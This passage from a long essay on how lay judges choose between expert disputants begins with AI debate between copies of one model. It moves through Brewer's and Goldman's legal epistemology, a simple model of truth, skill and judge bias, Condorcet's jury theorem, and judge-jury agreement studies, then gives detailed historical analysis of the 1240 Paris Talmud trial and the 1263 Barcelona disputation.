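If AI developers use the same model for both sides of a debate, most of these kinds of evidence no longer help the judge choose between the debaters. The two have the same credentials and past record, and training rewards both for winning. Other copies of the model are likely to share its mistakes. The judge has only the arguments left, and a better performance can no longer be a sign of greater expertise, because both debaters have the same expertise. It may come from chance, from the judge's own tastes, or from one answer being easier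 to defend, possibly because it is true.

### The sceptical case from law

The legal scholar Scott Brewer was more pessimistic than Goldman. His 1998 article on scientific testimony, summarised in *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018), considers four ways a lay judge or juror might choose between scientific witnesses.

Laypeople choosing between two experts might second-guess the science, but by assumption they do not understand it. They might look for general failures of reasoning such as self-contradiction, but few of an expert's errors are obvious enough for a layperson to notice. They might judge by a witness's manner, but it has no particular connection with the truth of the testimony. Credentials are more useful, but somebody has to judge whether the people who awarded them are experts, then whether the people who vouched for those people are, and so on. Opposing witnesses also often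 have equally good credentials. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a layperson will on average do no better than a coin toss.

Brewer thought such verdicts illegitimate even when they happened to be correct. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdict. He used the term "intellectual due process" for the requirement that courts reach factual findings in a non-arbitrary way.

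Some research on courts supports his doubts. In a survey of 400 American state judges that Dillon cites, 88 per cent called falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong) a useful guideline for screening scientific evidence, but only 6 per cent clearly understood the concept. In one experiment, the soundness of a psychological study made no significant difference to whether judges would admit it as evidence. In another, mock jurors relied on the experts' credentials when the testimony was highly complex. But jurors paid more attention to expert testimony when the two parties presented it than when a court-appointed expert gave it. Somebody who cannot define falsifiability may also still notice that a witness has avoided a question, and none of these findings directly measures how often a layperson picks the right expert.

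Goldman's track records can avoid the regress about credentials, because a novice can check a successful prediction without asking another expert, but they do not help when the two witnesses' records are equally good or equally unknown. In *No Need to Toss a Coin*, Ribeiro replies to both men that people should stop looking for a criterion, or set of criteria, that works in every case, because different kinds of testimony are reliable for different reasons. This answers the claim that laypeople can never choose rationally, but a juror still has to find out what kind of case he is in. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the problem altogether.

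Brewer proposed that the same person wear "two hats", legal authority and scientific competence. The medieval university master wore both when he determined a disputed question in his own subject. Dillon objects that no judge can be an expert in every science that comes before a court. He proposes instead that courts employ a staff of scientists, who would decide technical questions before the trial and testify during it. The judge or jury would still have to decide how far to trust their testimony.

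### An illustration: truth, skill and bias

Brewer's coin toss is not the worst that can happen. A coin has no preferences, whereas a judge may be steadily drawn to the wrong side. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that the judge picks the true side whenever

truth advantage + skill gap + bias + noise > 0

The truth advantage is how much easier the true side is to argue when both debaters are equally good. The skill gap is positive if the better debater is on the true side. Bias is positive if the judge already leans towards the truth and negative if he leans the other way. Noise covers everything accidental, such as a lapse of attention, and follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

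| Case | Truth advantage | Skill gap | Bias | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, no bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| False side more skilled | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 31% |
| False side more skilled, and judge biased against the truth | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 7% |

The truth is equally easy to argue for in all three cases. In the second, the skill gap more than cancels the advantage of arguing for the truth, so the judge would do better to toss a coin. Brewer's result corresponds to the case where the advantage and the skill gap sum to exactly zero before the noise is added.

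The same model shows why a good score does not prove that a debate worked. If the truth had no advantage but the judge had a bias of 1 in its favour, he would again be right 84 per cent of the time, and he would have reached the same verdicts without the debate.

Adding the terms together is unrealistic in at least one way. A skilled debater will look for the judge's biases and use them, so skill and bias can do more damage together than the sum implies. Nobody knows how large the truth advantage is in general. It was large in the debate about counting primes, as long as the debaters knew the counts, but an obfuscated argument can make it negative.

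### More judges, and the errors they share

Appointing more judges can reduce random error. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if judges are equally able, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, the majority of an odd-numbered panel is more likely to be right than any single member. As the panel grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. Three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time give a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time, and 41 such judges do so about 90 per cent.

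The theorem also implies that when each member is more often wrong than right, the majority is less reliable than any one of them. If each of the 41 is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 10 per cent of the time.

Independence matters as much as ability. If all 41 judges make their mistakes on the same questions, they always vote together, and the panel is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as any one judge. If they share only some of their mistakes, a larger panel is more accurate, but only up to a limit. Suppose a common false belief misleads every judge on one question in five, and each judge is independently right 75 per cent of the time on the others. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A panel of 41 will be right on nearly all the other questions, and so about 80 per cent of the time in total, but adding more judges from the same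 background cannot raise its accuracy above 80 per cent.

In the model of truth, skill and bias, a panel averages out only the noise that differs between its members. If 41 judges hear the debate in which the false side is more skilled by 1.5, each has a 31 per cent chance of being right. If their noise is independent, the majority is right in about one debate in 200, so the panel is much more consistent than a single judge but much less likely to be right.

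Goldman's point about followers therefore also applies to judges, including the panels in some debate experiments and the masters of Paris who condemned the Talmud in 1248. The masters belonged to the same university and the same Church.

### How often juries and judges agree

In a jury trial, the judge and the jury hear the same case, so researchers can compare their decisions. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided criminal cases that were before a jury, and 555 judges gave answers on 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from four American cities and counties in 2000–01. The judges in that study gave their verdicts before they heard the jury's.

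Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the earlier cases and 75 per cent of the later ones, if one counts half the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals. In most disagreements, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted. This happened in 19 per cent of cases in both studies, while the reverse happened in 3 per cent of the earlier cases and 6 per cent of the later ones. Agreement also varied widely by place, with 89 per cent in Maricopa County, Arizona, and 64 per cent in Washington, DC.

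Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate the complexity of the evidence from one to seven, and found little sign that judges and juries disagreed about the verdict more often in complicated cases. We would expect more disagreement in those cases if jurors often misunderstood the evidence.

| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, by judges' ratings | Agreement, by jurors' ratings |
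|---|---|---|
| Low (1–2) | 76% of 172 cases | 84% of 45 cases |
| Medium (3–5) | 81% of 104 cases | 75% of 214 cases |
| High (6–7) | 54% of 13 cases | 81% of 16 cases |

The 54 per cent comes from only 13 cases, and three more agreements would have raised it to 77 per cent. The study therefore gives good evidence about ordinary criminal trials but very little about the hardest ones, which are most like a dispute between experts.

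Eisenberg and colleagues think most of the disagreement arose because juries required stronger evidence than judges did to convict. Kalven and Zeisel had also suggested that in close cases juries feel free to act on values outside the law, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines. On either explanation, a judge and jury can understand the evidence equally well and still reach different verdicts.

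### Why agreement is not accuracy

According to Dillon, some studies count expert testimony as improving jurors' decisions if it brings those decisions closer to what a judge would have decided. Agreement with a judge would measure a jury's accuracy if judges were always right, but *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) finds the belief that judges have superior cognitive abilities "at best, exaggerated".

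Much of the agreement would also occur by chance. In the later study, judges would have convicted about 82 per cent of defendants, and juries convicted about 70 per cent, excluding hung juries. A judge and jury who chose verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 62 per cent of the time. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, compares this with the actual rate of agreement, which is 77 per cent when calculated in the same way.

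Spencer also shows how to estimate accuracy without knowing which verdicts were correct. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p*, and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For an agreement rate of 77 per cent, *p* is about 87 per cent. The equation also gives 13 per cent, because a judge and jury who were usually wrong would agree just as often. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, and Spencer simply takes the higher figure. For Kalven and Zeisel's cases, the same method gives 89 per cent.

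Even if the higher solution is the right one, Spencer expects these estimates to be too high, because judge and jury heard the same witnesses and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a convincing liar misled both of them in one case in ten. They would agree on the wrong verdict in all of those cases. To agree in 77 per cent of cases overall, each would have to be right about 85 per cent of the time in the remaining cases. Each would then be right in about 76 per cent of all cases, instead of 87.

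## Paris, 1240: judges who depended on the accuser's translations

Nicholas Donin came from La Rochelle in western France and, according to the Latin records of the Paris case, had hardly an equal in Hebrew. In the Hebrew account, the rabbis expelled him in about 1225 because he accepted only the written law of Moses and rejected their interpretation of it. The Latin records date his baptism to around 1236. Capelli (2017), in *Nicolas Donin, the Talmud Trial of 1240*, concludes that Donin criticised rabbinic texts long before he did so on behalf of the Church.

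Donin took 35 charges against the Talmud to Pope Gregory IX. In June 1239 the pope wrote to kings and bishops across western Europe, telling them to seize the Jews' books and investigate. Louis IX of France was the only monarch who complied.

The first nine charges concerned the authority Jews gave to the Talmud, and the next five concerned its rules for dealing with Christians. The others alleged insults to God, Jesus, Mary and the Church, unfair promises about the afterlife, and foolish stories about biblical figures. The list gave Latin passages under each charge, taken from the Talmud or from Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi who wrote the best-known commentaries on the Talmud and the Bible. Capelli (2019), in *De articulis litterarum Papae*, thinks that Donin probably put the passages into French and that someone else translated his French into Latin. The accuser had chosen every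 passage, and if Capelli is right, a churchman reading the list saw a translation of a translation.

### Who sat in judgment

Each side left a record, and Chazan, Hoff and Friedman (2012) published both in English in *The Trial of the Talmud*. The Hebrew record describes a public debate at the royal court, with Queen Blanche presiding. Donin disputed with Rabbi Yechiel of Paris on 25 and 26 June 1240 and with Rabbi Judah of Melun on the 27th. The king had also summoned Samuel ben Solomon and Moses of Coucy, but the account does not describe their turns. The Latin record is much shorter and summarises answers that Yechiel and Judah gave to three churchmen: the archbishop of Sens, the bishop of Senlis and the university's chancellor, Odo (or Eudes) of Châteauroux. It does not list Donin as present.

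Historians disagree about which record to trust. In 1931 Yitzhak Baer argued that the case was an inquisition, in which an accuser would have had no active part, so the debate in the Hebrew account had to be a literary invention. Chazan (1988), in *The Condemnation of the Talmud Reconsidered*, agreed that it was an inquisition but thought the Latin "confessions" close to worthless and relied on the Hebrew account for the main issues. Judah Galinsky compared the Hebrew manuscripts and considers the one now in Moscow earlier than the Paris copy. The Moscow manuscript describes something closer to a committee of clerics deciding whether Donin's material was enough to condemn the Talmud.

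In *The Trial of 1240 against the Talmud*, Fidora (2022) revives Jeremy Cohen's suggestion that there were two proceedings. According to the introduction to the Latin confessions, the case had been argued before King Louis for some time when he finally appointed the three churchmen as "hearers", a technical term for judges. On this reading, a debate at court came first and a church inquiry followed. This is the most convincing solution because it explains why the two records name different people without treating either as a fiction. Neither record is a transcript. A student of Yechiel's probably wrote the Hebrew account, which presents Yechiel as the winner and leaves out the sentence against the Talmud. The Latin list of charges cites 52 passages and the Hebrew account 54, but Capelli found only 13 that appear in both.

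In the Hebrew account, Yechiel appeals to Blanche for fair treatment and she answers one of his questions, but the account omits the sentence, so it does not show whether she had any say in it. Nothing in these studies suggests that she or the three churchmen could read Hebrew or Aramaic. They could, however, check Donin's translations by asking the rabbis whether the passages were in the Talmud, and much of the church inquiry seems to have consisted of this. The record repeatedly notes that a rabbi "conceded" something "and it is in the Talmud". According to Capelli, the two rabbis apparently admitted almost every charge put to them.

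This was a reasonable test of whether Donin had invented his quotations, and he mostly passed it. But a genuine passage can still mean something other than what the accuser says. In a ten-line Hebrew fragment in the Vatican, which Galinsky considers the oldest version, the judges admit Yechiel alone and tell him to answer "yes" or "no" about what his books contained. Under that rule, a defendant could confirm a quotation but not explain it. In the longer Hebrew versions, Yechiel has much more freedom to respond.

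He was not safe when he spoke, however. By Pope Gregory's count, crusaders had killed 2,500 Jews in northern and western France in 1236, and the duke of Brittany had expelled the Jews from his lands two months before the disputation. In the Hebrew account, Donin asks where God's miracles were during the massacres.

Odo was hardly neutral either. A Jewish book of arguments against Christianity, written in Paris within a few years of the trial, reports that Odo once accused Yechiel and another rabbi of consuming Christian blood. His evidence was a verse in Numbers about a people that does not rest until it has "drunk the blood of the slain". The rabbis did not answer. The writer complains that they should have quoted the first half of the verse, which compares the people to a lion and so makes the drinking of blood a figure of speech. If Odo took the rabbis' silence for an admission, he misunderstood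 a verse he could have read in full in his own Latin Bible.

### Two wrong dates for the Talmud

The first checkable claim in the Hebrew account is Donin's statement that the Talmud was 400 years old, when it was about 700. Yechiel replied that it was more than 1,500 years old, a larger error than Donin's.

The Talmud's age mattered to both arguments. Donin wanted it to look like a recent human invention. Yechiel argued that Christians had known the Talmud for centuries without objecting, and that Saint Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, had known all of it. Jerome died in 420, before the Babylonian Talmud was complete.

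In the Moscow manuscript, Yechiel contradicts himself about the Talmud's age. He first says that two rabbis, Ravina and Rav Ashi, had it written down 1,500 years earlier, or about 260 BC. Later he says they did so some years after the reign of Vespasian, a Roman emperor of the first century AD. A cleric who knew when Vespasian ruled could have noticed the conflict without knowing Hebrew. A copyist may have introduced the mistake, and Donin may have had a reason for his date. The historian Israel Ta-Shma suggested that Donin was counting from the Talmud's arrival in Christian Europe. But neither record mentions a judge asking either man how he knew his date.

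### "Kill the best of the gentiles"

The tenth charge accused the Jews of having a law that said "Kill the best Christian". Where the charge said "Christian", the passage quoted beneath it had *goyim*, Hebrew for "nations" or "gentiles", which the translator had left untranslated in the Latin text.

The quotation came from Rashi's commentary on the passage in Exodus where Pharaoh sends chariots after the escaping Israelites. Rashi asks where the horses came from, since a plague had killed the Egyptians' animals. He answers that some Egyptians had feared God's warning and brought their animals indoors, and that these God-fearing people then lent Pharaoh their horses. "For this reason", he adds, Rabbi Shimon said to kill the best of the gentiles. Donin included all of this in his list and concluded that one may kill a good gentile as readily as a bad one.

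In the debate, Yechiel asked Donin which rabbinic book the saying came from. Donin did not know, but replied that Rashi was a great scholar whom the Jews trusted more than Moses. Yechiel then named the tractate *Soferim* as a source and quoted the saying as "*In war* you should kill the best of the goyim". He explained that the rule applied to an enemy who had come to kill you.

Ragacs (2019), in *Paris 1240*, compared the manuscripts and found that Rashi's wording most plausibly came from the *Mekhilta*, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, whose version lacks the words "in war". Yechiel had quoted a different version that better suited his defence. Each man could have produced a genuine text to support his wording. An audience would probably have thought Yechiel the better scholar because he could name a source and Donin could not, but naming a source did not show that Rashi's version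 contained the words "in war".

The judges could not compare the two Hebrew versions. But Donin's list quoted Rashi's text fairly fully and misdescribed it in the heading. The judges could see that the heading had "Christian" where the quotation had *goyim*, and that the saying followed a story about an army pursuing refugees. Anyone who read past the heading could find some support for Yechiel's explanation in Donin's own translation.

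No surviving document contains a ruling on each charge, and the Latin confessions do not mention this one. They do record Yechiel using the same defence for a related passage, about not leaving animals alone with gentiles. He said that he did not understand it to refer to Christians. The record contains the comment "let whoever wishes believe him" and the statement that he lied, but no reason is given.

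### A man named Jesus

Two of the charges concerned Jesus directly. One cited passages about a man the Jews hanged on the eve of Passover. The other cited a passage in which Jesus is punished in hell, in boiling excrement, for mocking the words of the sages.

Yechiel did not deny that the passages existed. In the Vatican fragment he answers that they refer to another Jesus, since many men had that name. Donin then reads from a wax tablet that this one was called Jesus of Nazareth. Yechiel replies that everyone named Louis who is born in Paris is called Louis of Paris, and that Nazareth, also a town, could have had several men named Jesus.

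In the Latin record, Yechiel admits that the man was "Jesus the Nazarene", the son of Mary, born of adultery and hanged on the eve of Passover. But he says that this man lived in the time of Titus and was not the Christians' Jesus. Titus was the Roman general who destroyed Jerusalem in AD 70, about forty years after the crucifixion. The record says that Yechiel could not identify this other man, "from which it is clear enough that he was lying". Judah gave the same defence, and the record calls him a liar too.

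The judges could check part of this themselves. The New Testament mentions another man called Jesus, a companion of Paul's also known as Justus, so the name was not unique. They could also see that, if Yechiel was right, the two men shared a name, a home town, a mother's name and a season of execution. A shared name is an ordinary coincidence, but all four together are much harder to explain as coincidence. This was a better reason for doubt than the one in the record, because a person can know that a passage is not about the famous Jesus without knowing whom it is about.

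The judges depended on the rabbis for the date when Jesus lived. In the passage about hell, a nephew of Titus raises the spirits of three dead men, Titus, Balaam and Jesus. The conjuring must therefore take place after Titus's death, but this does not show when Jesus lived, because Balaam, who is raised too, lived in the time of Moses. A judge with a translation of the whole page could have seen that Yechiel's date did not follow from it.

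Yechiel had reason to deny that the passages meant the Christian Jesus whether or not he believed it, because admitting it would have meant admitting blasphemy before a royal court. His denial was therefore weaker evidence than earlier Jewish commentaries, written by people who were not on trial, would have been. The Latin record cites two commentators, Rashi and a certain Jacob, probably Rashi's grandson Jacob ben Meir, and reports Judah as saying that both identified the hanged man as Jesus of Nazareth. Fidora points out that Jacob's own comment on one of the passages states "quite the opposite". So the judges' record cited Jacob for the prosecution, although his commentary from the previous century already contained the defence that this was a different man.

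The mistake may not have been Judah's. In the record he says the man was hanged on the eve of Passover and "on the eve of the Sabbath". The second phrase is missing from Donin's charges and from the Hebrew account, but it occurs in a Latin translation of the Talmud that churchmen made in 1244–45. Fidora infers that the compiler of the case file revised the confessions after that date, and thinks the remarks about lying may also be later additions. An editor who knew how the case had ended therefore wrote part of what looks like a transcript of the rabbis' words.

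Many scholars now think Donin was right about the main point, that the Talmud attacks Jesus of Nazareth. The historian Peter Schäfer, for example, argues that the Babylonian Talmud does so in several places. Others have argued that some of the passages were originally about someone else and that later scribes added Jesus's name. Donin at least quoted real passages, and specialists still defend his reading of them. On this charge the judges were probably right about what the text meant, although the reason they recorded was poor.

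### The man who gave all his children to Molech

The Hebrew account opens the debate proper with a law from the tractate *Sanhedrin*. Leviticus orders the death penalty for anyone who gives "of his seed" to the god Molech. The rabbis took "of" to mean only some of his children, and inferred that a man who gave *all* of them was exempt. Donin asked who could believe that a man was guilty if he sacrificed some of his children but innocent if he sacrificed every one. According to the Paris manuscript, the bishops laughed and the queen was astonished. In the Moscow manuscript, the crowd laughs.

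Yechiel asked whether it was worse to kill one person or two. The queen said two, and he agreed. He then explained that under Jewish law a condemned man confesses before he dies, and his execution atones for his sin. A man who has given all his children has sinned so terribly that no human court may offer him this atonement. His exemption from execution is therefore the harsher punishment, because the court must leave him to God.

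Galinsky suspected that the Hebrew account's author added this exchange, because the fragment and the Latin confessions do not contain it. Ragacs found good evidence that it took place. Moses of Coucy, one of the four rabbis whom the king summoned, gave the same explanation in a law book he finished in 1247, and called it a reply to "the infidels". Odo also sets out Yechiel's reasoning in a sermon and argues against it. He says that both sinners are damned if neither repents, and that both are saved if they do repent, because God promises in Ezekiel to forgive any wicked man who turns from his sins. He concludes that it makes no sense to treat one of them as beyond atonement.

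Donin had quoted this law accurately, and the judges could find the "of" in their own Latin Bibles. They had to take Yechiel's word that Jews understood the law as he described, but a theologian could judge whether the explanation made sense. Odo's sermon shows that at least one judge understood the defence and had a serious objection to it. But he made the objection from a pulpit, where Yechiel could not answer that he had been speaking only of what a human court may do. Odo had also already decided what the law showed, since he introduced it as an example of how the Jews falsified scripture.

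### The condemnation and the burning

The court found against the Talmud, but its sentence from 1240 does not survive, so historians must infer the grounds. Chazan argues that the churchmen condemned the Talmud for particular blasphemies and errors, not as a heretical replacement for the Bible. In the Hebrew account, Donin cites over thirty rabbinic texts against Yechiel, none of them from the nine charges about the Talmud's authority. The evidence supports Chazan's argument less clearly if one trusts the Latin confessions more than he did. In them, Yechiel says that Jewish schools read the Talmud more than the Bible, and Judah says that breaking the sages' commands is a greater sin than breaking the written law.

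The two records also disagree about how much of the Talmud the rabbis defended. In the Hebrew account, Yechiel says that he believes in all its laws, but that nobody is obliged to believe its aggadah. In the Latin record, he says only that the Talmud "never lied". Judah does draw the distinction there, saying that everything in the Talmud was true but that he gave weight only to what concerned the law. His answer is again followed by the comment that he lied. If the judges had accepted the distinction, many of the charges about foolish stories would have been much weaker.

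The king's men brought the confiscated books to Paris and burned them in the Place de Grève. The introduction to Donin's charges in the main Latin manuscript gives fourteen cartloads on one day and six on another. Two other manuscripts give twenty-four for the first day, and a copyist could easily have added an extra Roman numeral ten. Many accounts date the burning to June 1242, but the historian Paul Lawrence Rose has argued for June 1241, a year Capelli considers probable. Thomas of Cantimpré, a contemporary friar, claimed that an archbishop had caused the delay after the trial because the Jews had bribed him.

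### The review of 1244–48

Gregory died in 1241. Innocent IV, who became pope in 1243, at first continued Gregory's policy and in 1244 urged Louis to take further action against the Talmud. French rabbis then appealed to Innocent, arguing that without the Talmud they could not understand the Bible or the rest of their law, and the Church officially tolerated their practice of that law. Innocent accepted the argument. In a letter of 1247 he told Louis that he had ordered Odo, by now a cardinal and the pope's representative in France, to have the books inspected, to tolerate whatever he could "without injury to the Christian faith", and to return those parts to the rabbis.

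Odo had already commissioned a much larger translation. The *Extractiones de Talmud* of 1244–45 contained almost 2,000 passages in Latin, compared with about fifty in Donin's charges. Fidora (2017), in *The Latin Talmud and its Place in Medieval Anti-Jewish Polemic*, thinks it likely that Innocent had asked for the case to be reconsidered before the surviving letter of 1247, and that this request led to the translation. It supplied much of what the judges of 1240 had lacked. The passages followed the order of the Talmud, so a reader had a better idea of where each one came from. The main manuscript also underlines explanations by Rashi or the translators, which distinguishes them from the Talmud's own words.

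The translation still had a Christian sponsor, and converts probably did much of the work. Rabbis do not appear to have chosen any of the passages. A second version rearranged the extracts by controversial subject, and Fidora finds that it imitates Donin's list. Even if every sentence were translated accurately, a reader would still meet the offensive passages together and might never see the ordinary legal discussion that fills most of the Talmud.

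Odo answered the pope in August 1247. He conceded that the Talmud contained a few good things but argued that it deserved condemnation anyway. Citing Jerome, he wrote that every false doctrine contains some truth. He added that the Church condemns heretics even though they are not wrong about everything.

Under this rule, a better translation could not have helped the defence. If one serious error is enough to condemn a book, further passages can strengthen the case against it, but harmless ones cannot outweigh the error. Fuller evidence could have saved the Talmud only if it had shown that every serious charge was mistaken, and some of Donin's quotations were accurate. A full translation would have been very useful for answering Innocent's question, which was what parts of the Talmud the Church could tolerate, but Odo instead judged whether the Talmud as a whole deserved to survive.

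On 15 May 1248 he gave his sentence. It states that the rabbis had presented the books, that he and expert, God-fearing men had examined them carefully, and that the books contained "innumerable errors, abuses, blasphemies, and wickednesses". On the advice of a specially assembled panel that included masters of the university, he condemned the books and refused to return them. The sentence quotes no passages and mentions no reply from the rabbis. It says that the contents "bring shame to those who mention them and horror to those who hear them". Chazan traces these words to the letter in which Gregory ordered the investigation in 1239, before the disputation, the inquiry and the translation of almost 2,000 passages.

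The additional judges made little difference, partly because they shared the training and loyalties of the first ones. The chairman had sat on the inquiry of 1240, preached against one of the rabbis' explanations and written to the pope that the first verdict was right. The outcome could have been the same even if everyone on the panel read the Latin correctly. A rabbi with the right to propose passages and answer objections might have changed what the panel read, and a different chairman might have asked it the pope's question.

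Innocent's approach had more influence later. *Disputation and Desecration*, a review of the English edition of the sources, says that a shift from open persecution to strict censorship began with his exchange with Odo. A later pope, Clement IV, ordered the return of Jewish books that were free of blasphemy. In Aragon, King James I assigned a group that included the convert Paul Christiani to decide which books those were.

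## Barcelona, 1263: a king's praise and two opposite records

Nicholas Donin had asked the Church to condemn the Talmud. Paul Christiani instead treated it as evidence for Christianity, and said he could prove from it that the Messiah had already come. In July 1263 he tried to do so in Barcelona before King James I of Aragon. His opponent was Moses ben Nahman of Girona, known as Nahmanides, the leading rabbi in Catalonia.

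Two reports of the debate survive, and each side wins in its own. Nahmanides's account, in *The Disputation of Barcelona (1263)*, is written in Hebrew and in the first person, and in it he wins nearly every exchange. The Latin report in the same collection is much shorter, names no author and carries the king's seal. Tinson (2024), in *1263*, finds that the two largely agree on which texts the speakers discussed but differ on how well each man argued. Whatever appears in both is fairly safe evidence, because the writers favored opposite sides.

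### Proving Christianity from Jewish books

Christiani was originally called Saul of Montpellier and had a rabbinic education, according to *The Hebrew language of the Disputation of Barcelona* (Bianchi, 2024). He joined the Dominicans, an order of preaching friars, who sent him to convert the Jews of Provence, but he had no success there. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's entry *Christiani, Pablo*, he then persuaded Raymond of Penyafort, an influential Dominican and the king's confessor, to arrange a debate with Nahmanides.

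A Jew could not reject the Talmud as easily as he could reject the Gospels. A debater who quotes a book that his opponent already accepts does not have to prove that the book is reliable. But the king still depended on the two speakers to tell him whether each passage meant what Christiani said and whether Jews had to believe it. Christian debaters used the same method at Tortosa in 1413–14.

### Rules under which only one side could lose

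In the Hebrew report, Nahmanides agrees to take part if he may speak freely. Raymond replies that he may, so long as he does not blaspheme, and everyone consents. Riera i Sans (2014), in *Moixè ben Nahman, Bonastruc de Porta*, prints a royal document of 1265 that supports this. In it, James states that he is certain he and Raymond gave Nahmanides this freedom, though the limit on blasphemy does not appear in the document.

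The Hebrew report lists three questions: whether the Messiah had come, whether he was divine or human, and whether Jews or Christians observed the true law. In the Latin report, Christiani sets out to prove that the Messiah had come, that he was to be both divine and human, that he had suffered and died to save mankind, and that the Jewish laws and ceremonies had ended with his coming.

The Latin report also says that the Christian faith was not in dispute, "because of its certitude", and that the purpose was to destroy the Jews' errors and shake their confidence. So however well Nahmanides argued, the king could not rule that Judaism was right. Nahmanides could at most show that Christiani had not proved his case from Jewish books.

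### A king, a royal judge and a friar who denied ruling

James presided, but neither report explains what he was supposed to decide, or how. He also joined in the argument. Nahmanides protested that the agreed conditions barred the king from debating, but answered him. Master William, the royal judge, also put objections to Nahmanides.

The friars' position was no clearer. Christiani quoted Jacob's promise in Genesis that the sceptre would not pass from Judah "until Shiloh comes". He took Shiloh to be the Messiah, and argued that since the Jews no longer had a ruler, the Messiah must have come. Nahmanides replied that the promise allowed for interruptions, such as the seventy years of exile in Babylonia. Peter of Genoa, a Franciscan, agreed that the verse allowed a suspension. Nahmanides at once told the king that Peter had ruled in his favour. "I have not made a ruling," Peter answered.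 He added that seventy years was a suspension, but more than a thousand years without a king was an abolition.

James could have found both the promise and the exile in a Latin Bible. He would have had to judge for himself how long a suspension may last before it becomes an end, because no book contained the answer.

The Latin version of this exchange wrongly states that the Jews no longer had exilarchs, the heads of the Jewish community in Babylonia, after the death of Christ. Exilarchs held office long after that. In this account, Nahmanides offers to prove as much, fails, and confesses that there have been none for 850 years. Counting back from 1263 gives 413, nearly four centuries after the crucifixion, so the supposed confession fits what he had offered to prove. Christiani's argument could still hold despite the mistake, because it required only that the Jews had no ruler in 1263.

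According to Bianchi, an unnamed Jew who was not one of the main speakers helped with the Hebrew on one occasion, confirming that *yom*, a word in one of the disputed prophecies, basically meant "day". Arnau de Segarra, another Dominican, cited Saint Jerome for the view that its plural could also mean "years". Both could be right, so a bystander could tell the king the word's usual meaning but could not settle its meaning in that prophecy.

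### Why did the rabbis stay Jewish?

Before Christiani had quoted any passages, Nahmanides asked how his claim could be true. Jesus died before the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. Rabbi Akiva and his colleagues came after its destruction, and Rav Ashi, whom Nahmanides named as the compiler of the Talmud, lived about four hundred years after it. If these men had believed that Jesus was the Messiah, he asked, why did they, their children and their students all live and die as Jews? Did Christiani, who had become a Christian after reading their words, understand their teachings better than they did?

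James could follow this objection without any Hebrew. He needed to know only that these rabbis lived after Jesus and had not become Christians, and Christiani disputed neither point. In the Hebrew report, Christiani complains that Nahmanides is making long speeches to stop the debate, and moves on to his first proof. The Latin report leaves out Nahmanides' objection.

Christiani had a better reply available. Tinson describes the friars as looking for an original layer of truth in the rabbinic books, which they believed the Jews had since wilfully misinterpreted. On this theory, a rabbi could hand down evidence that Jesus was the Messiah without accepting it. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican of the same period, also thought the Jewish sages of Jesus's time knew he was the Messiah and rejected him anyway.

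The theory answers Nahmanides's question, but it is very hard to test because it fits whether a rabbi converted, having seen the truth, or refused, denying it. A sceptical judge could at least have asked why people determined to deny the truth had kept the evidence in books they taught to their students.

### The Messiah born on the day the Temple fell

Christiani's next proof was a story from a rabbinic commentary on Lamentations. A Jew is ploughing when his ox lows, and a passing Arab tells him to unhitch it because the Temple has fallen. The ox lows again, and the Arab tells him to hitch it up because his Messiah has been born. Christiani concluded that the Messiah had come.

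Nahmanides said he did not believe the story but that it supported his own side. If the Messiah was born on the day the Temple fell, he could not be Jesus, who had died decades before. Nahmanides put the birth of Jesus about two hundred years before the fall of the Temple, and added that by the Christians' reckoning it was seventy-three. Modern historians would say the Christian figure was about right and his own more than a century out. He made a serious mistake about a date, as both Donin and Yechiel had at Paris, but his argument did not depend on it, because Jesus was born too early on either figure.

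In the Hebrew report, Christiani has no answer. Master William then objects that the question is whether the Messiah has come, not whether he was Jesus. This was a fair reading of the first proposition, but to convert Jews to Christianity, the friars needed the Messiah to be Jesus. In the Latin report, Nahmanides himself says that if anyone could prove the Messiah had come, it could only be Jesus. Combined with the story, this would mean that a child born in AD 70 was a man who had died about forty years earlier. A judge who knew those two dates could see that the story, taken literally, did not support Christianity. The story could still show that at least one Jewish author had placed the Messiah's birth in the past, which was a problem for Nahmanides too.

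Nahmanides answered William by distinguishing between being born and coming. Moses came as the Israelites' redeemer when he stood before Pharaoh, not on the day he was born. The king then asked how a man born more than a thousand years earlier could still be alive. Nahmanides mentioned Adam and Methuselah, whose ages James could check in Genesis. When the king asked where the Messiah was now, Nahmanides joked that a royal courier might find him at the gates of Toledo. At the next session he answered seriously that the Messiah lived in the earthly paradise.

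The Latin report includes the paradise and the distinction between being born and coming, but omits the objection about the date. In it, Nahmanides is "vanquished by proper proofs" and concedes that the Messiah was born "a thousand years ago". The Temple fell 1,193 years before the disputation, and Jesus was born about seventy years before that. A round thousand could mean either date, so a reader of the Latin alone would not learn that the story's date excluded Jesus.

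James could have weighed another argument for himself, since any king knew that wars continued. The University of Texas at Austin quotes it from the Hebrew report. Isaiah had prophesied that in the Messiah's time nations would no longer learn war. Nahmanides pointed out that the world had been full of violence since the time of Jesus, and told James how hard he and his knights would find it to give up fighting. A Christian could reply that the prophecy concerned Christ's return, which would make the dispute about interpretation again. It is also uncertain whether Nahmanides said this to the king or added it when he wrote his account.

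### Did a Jew have to believe the story?

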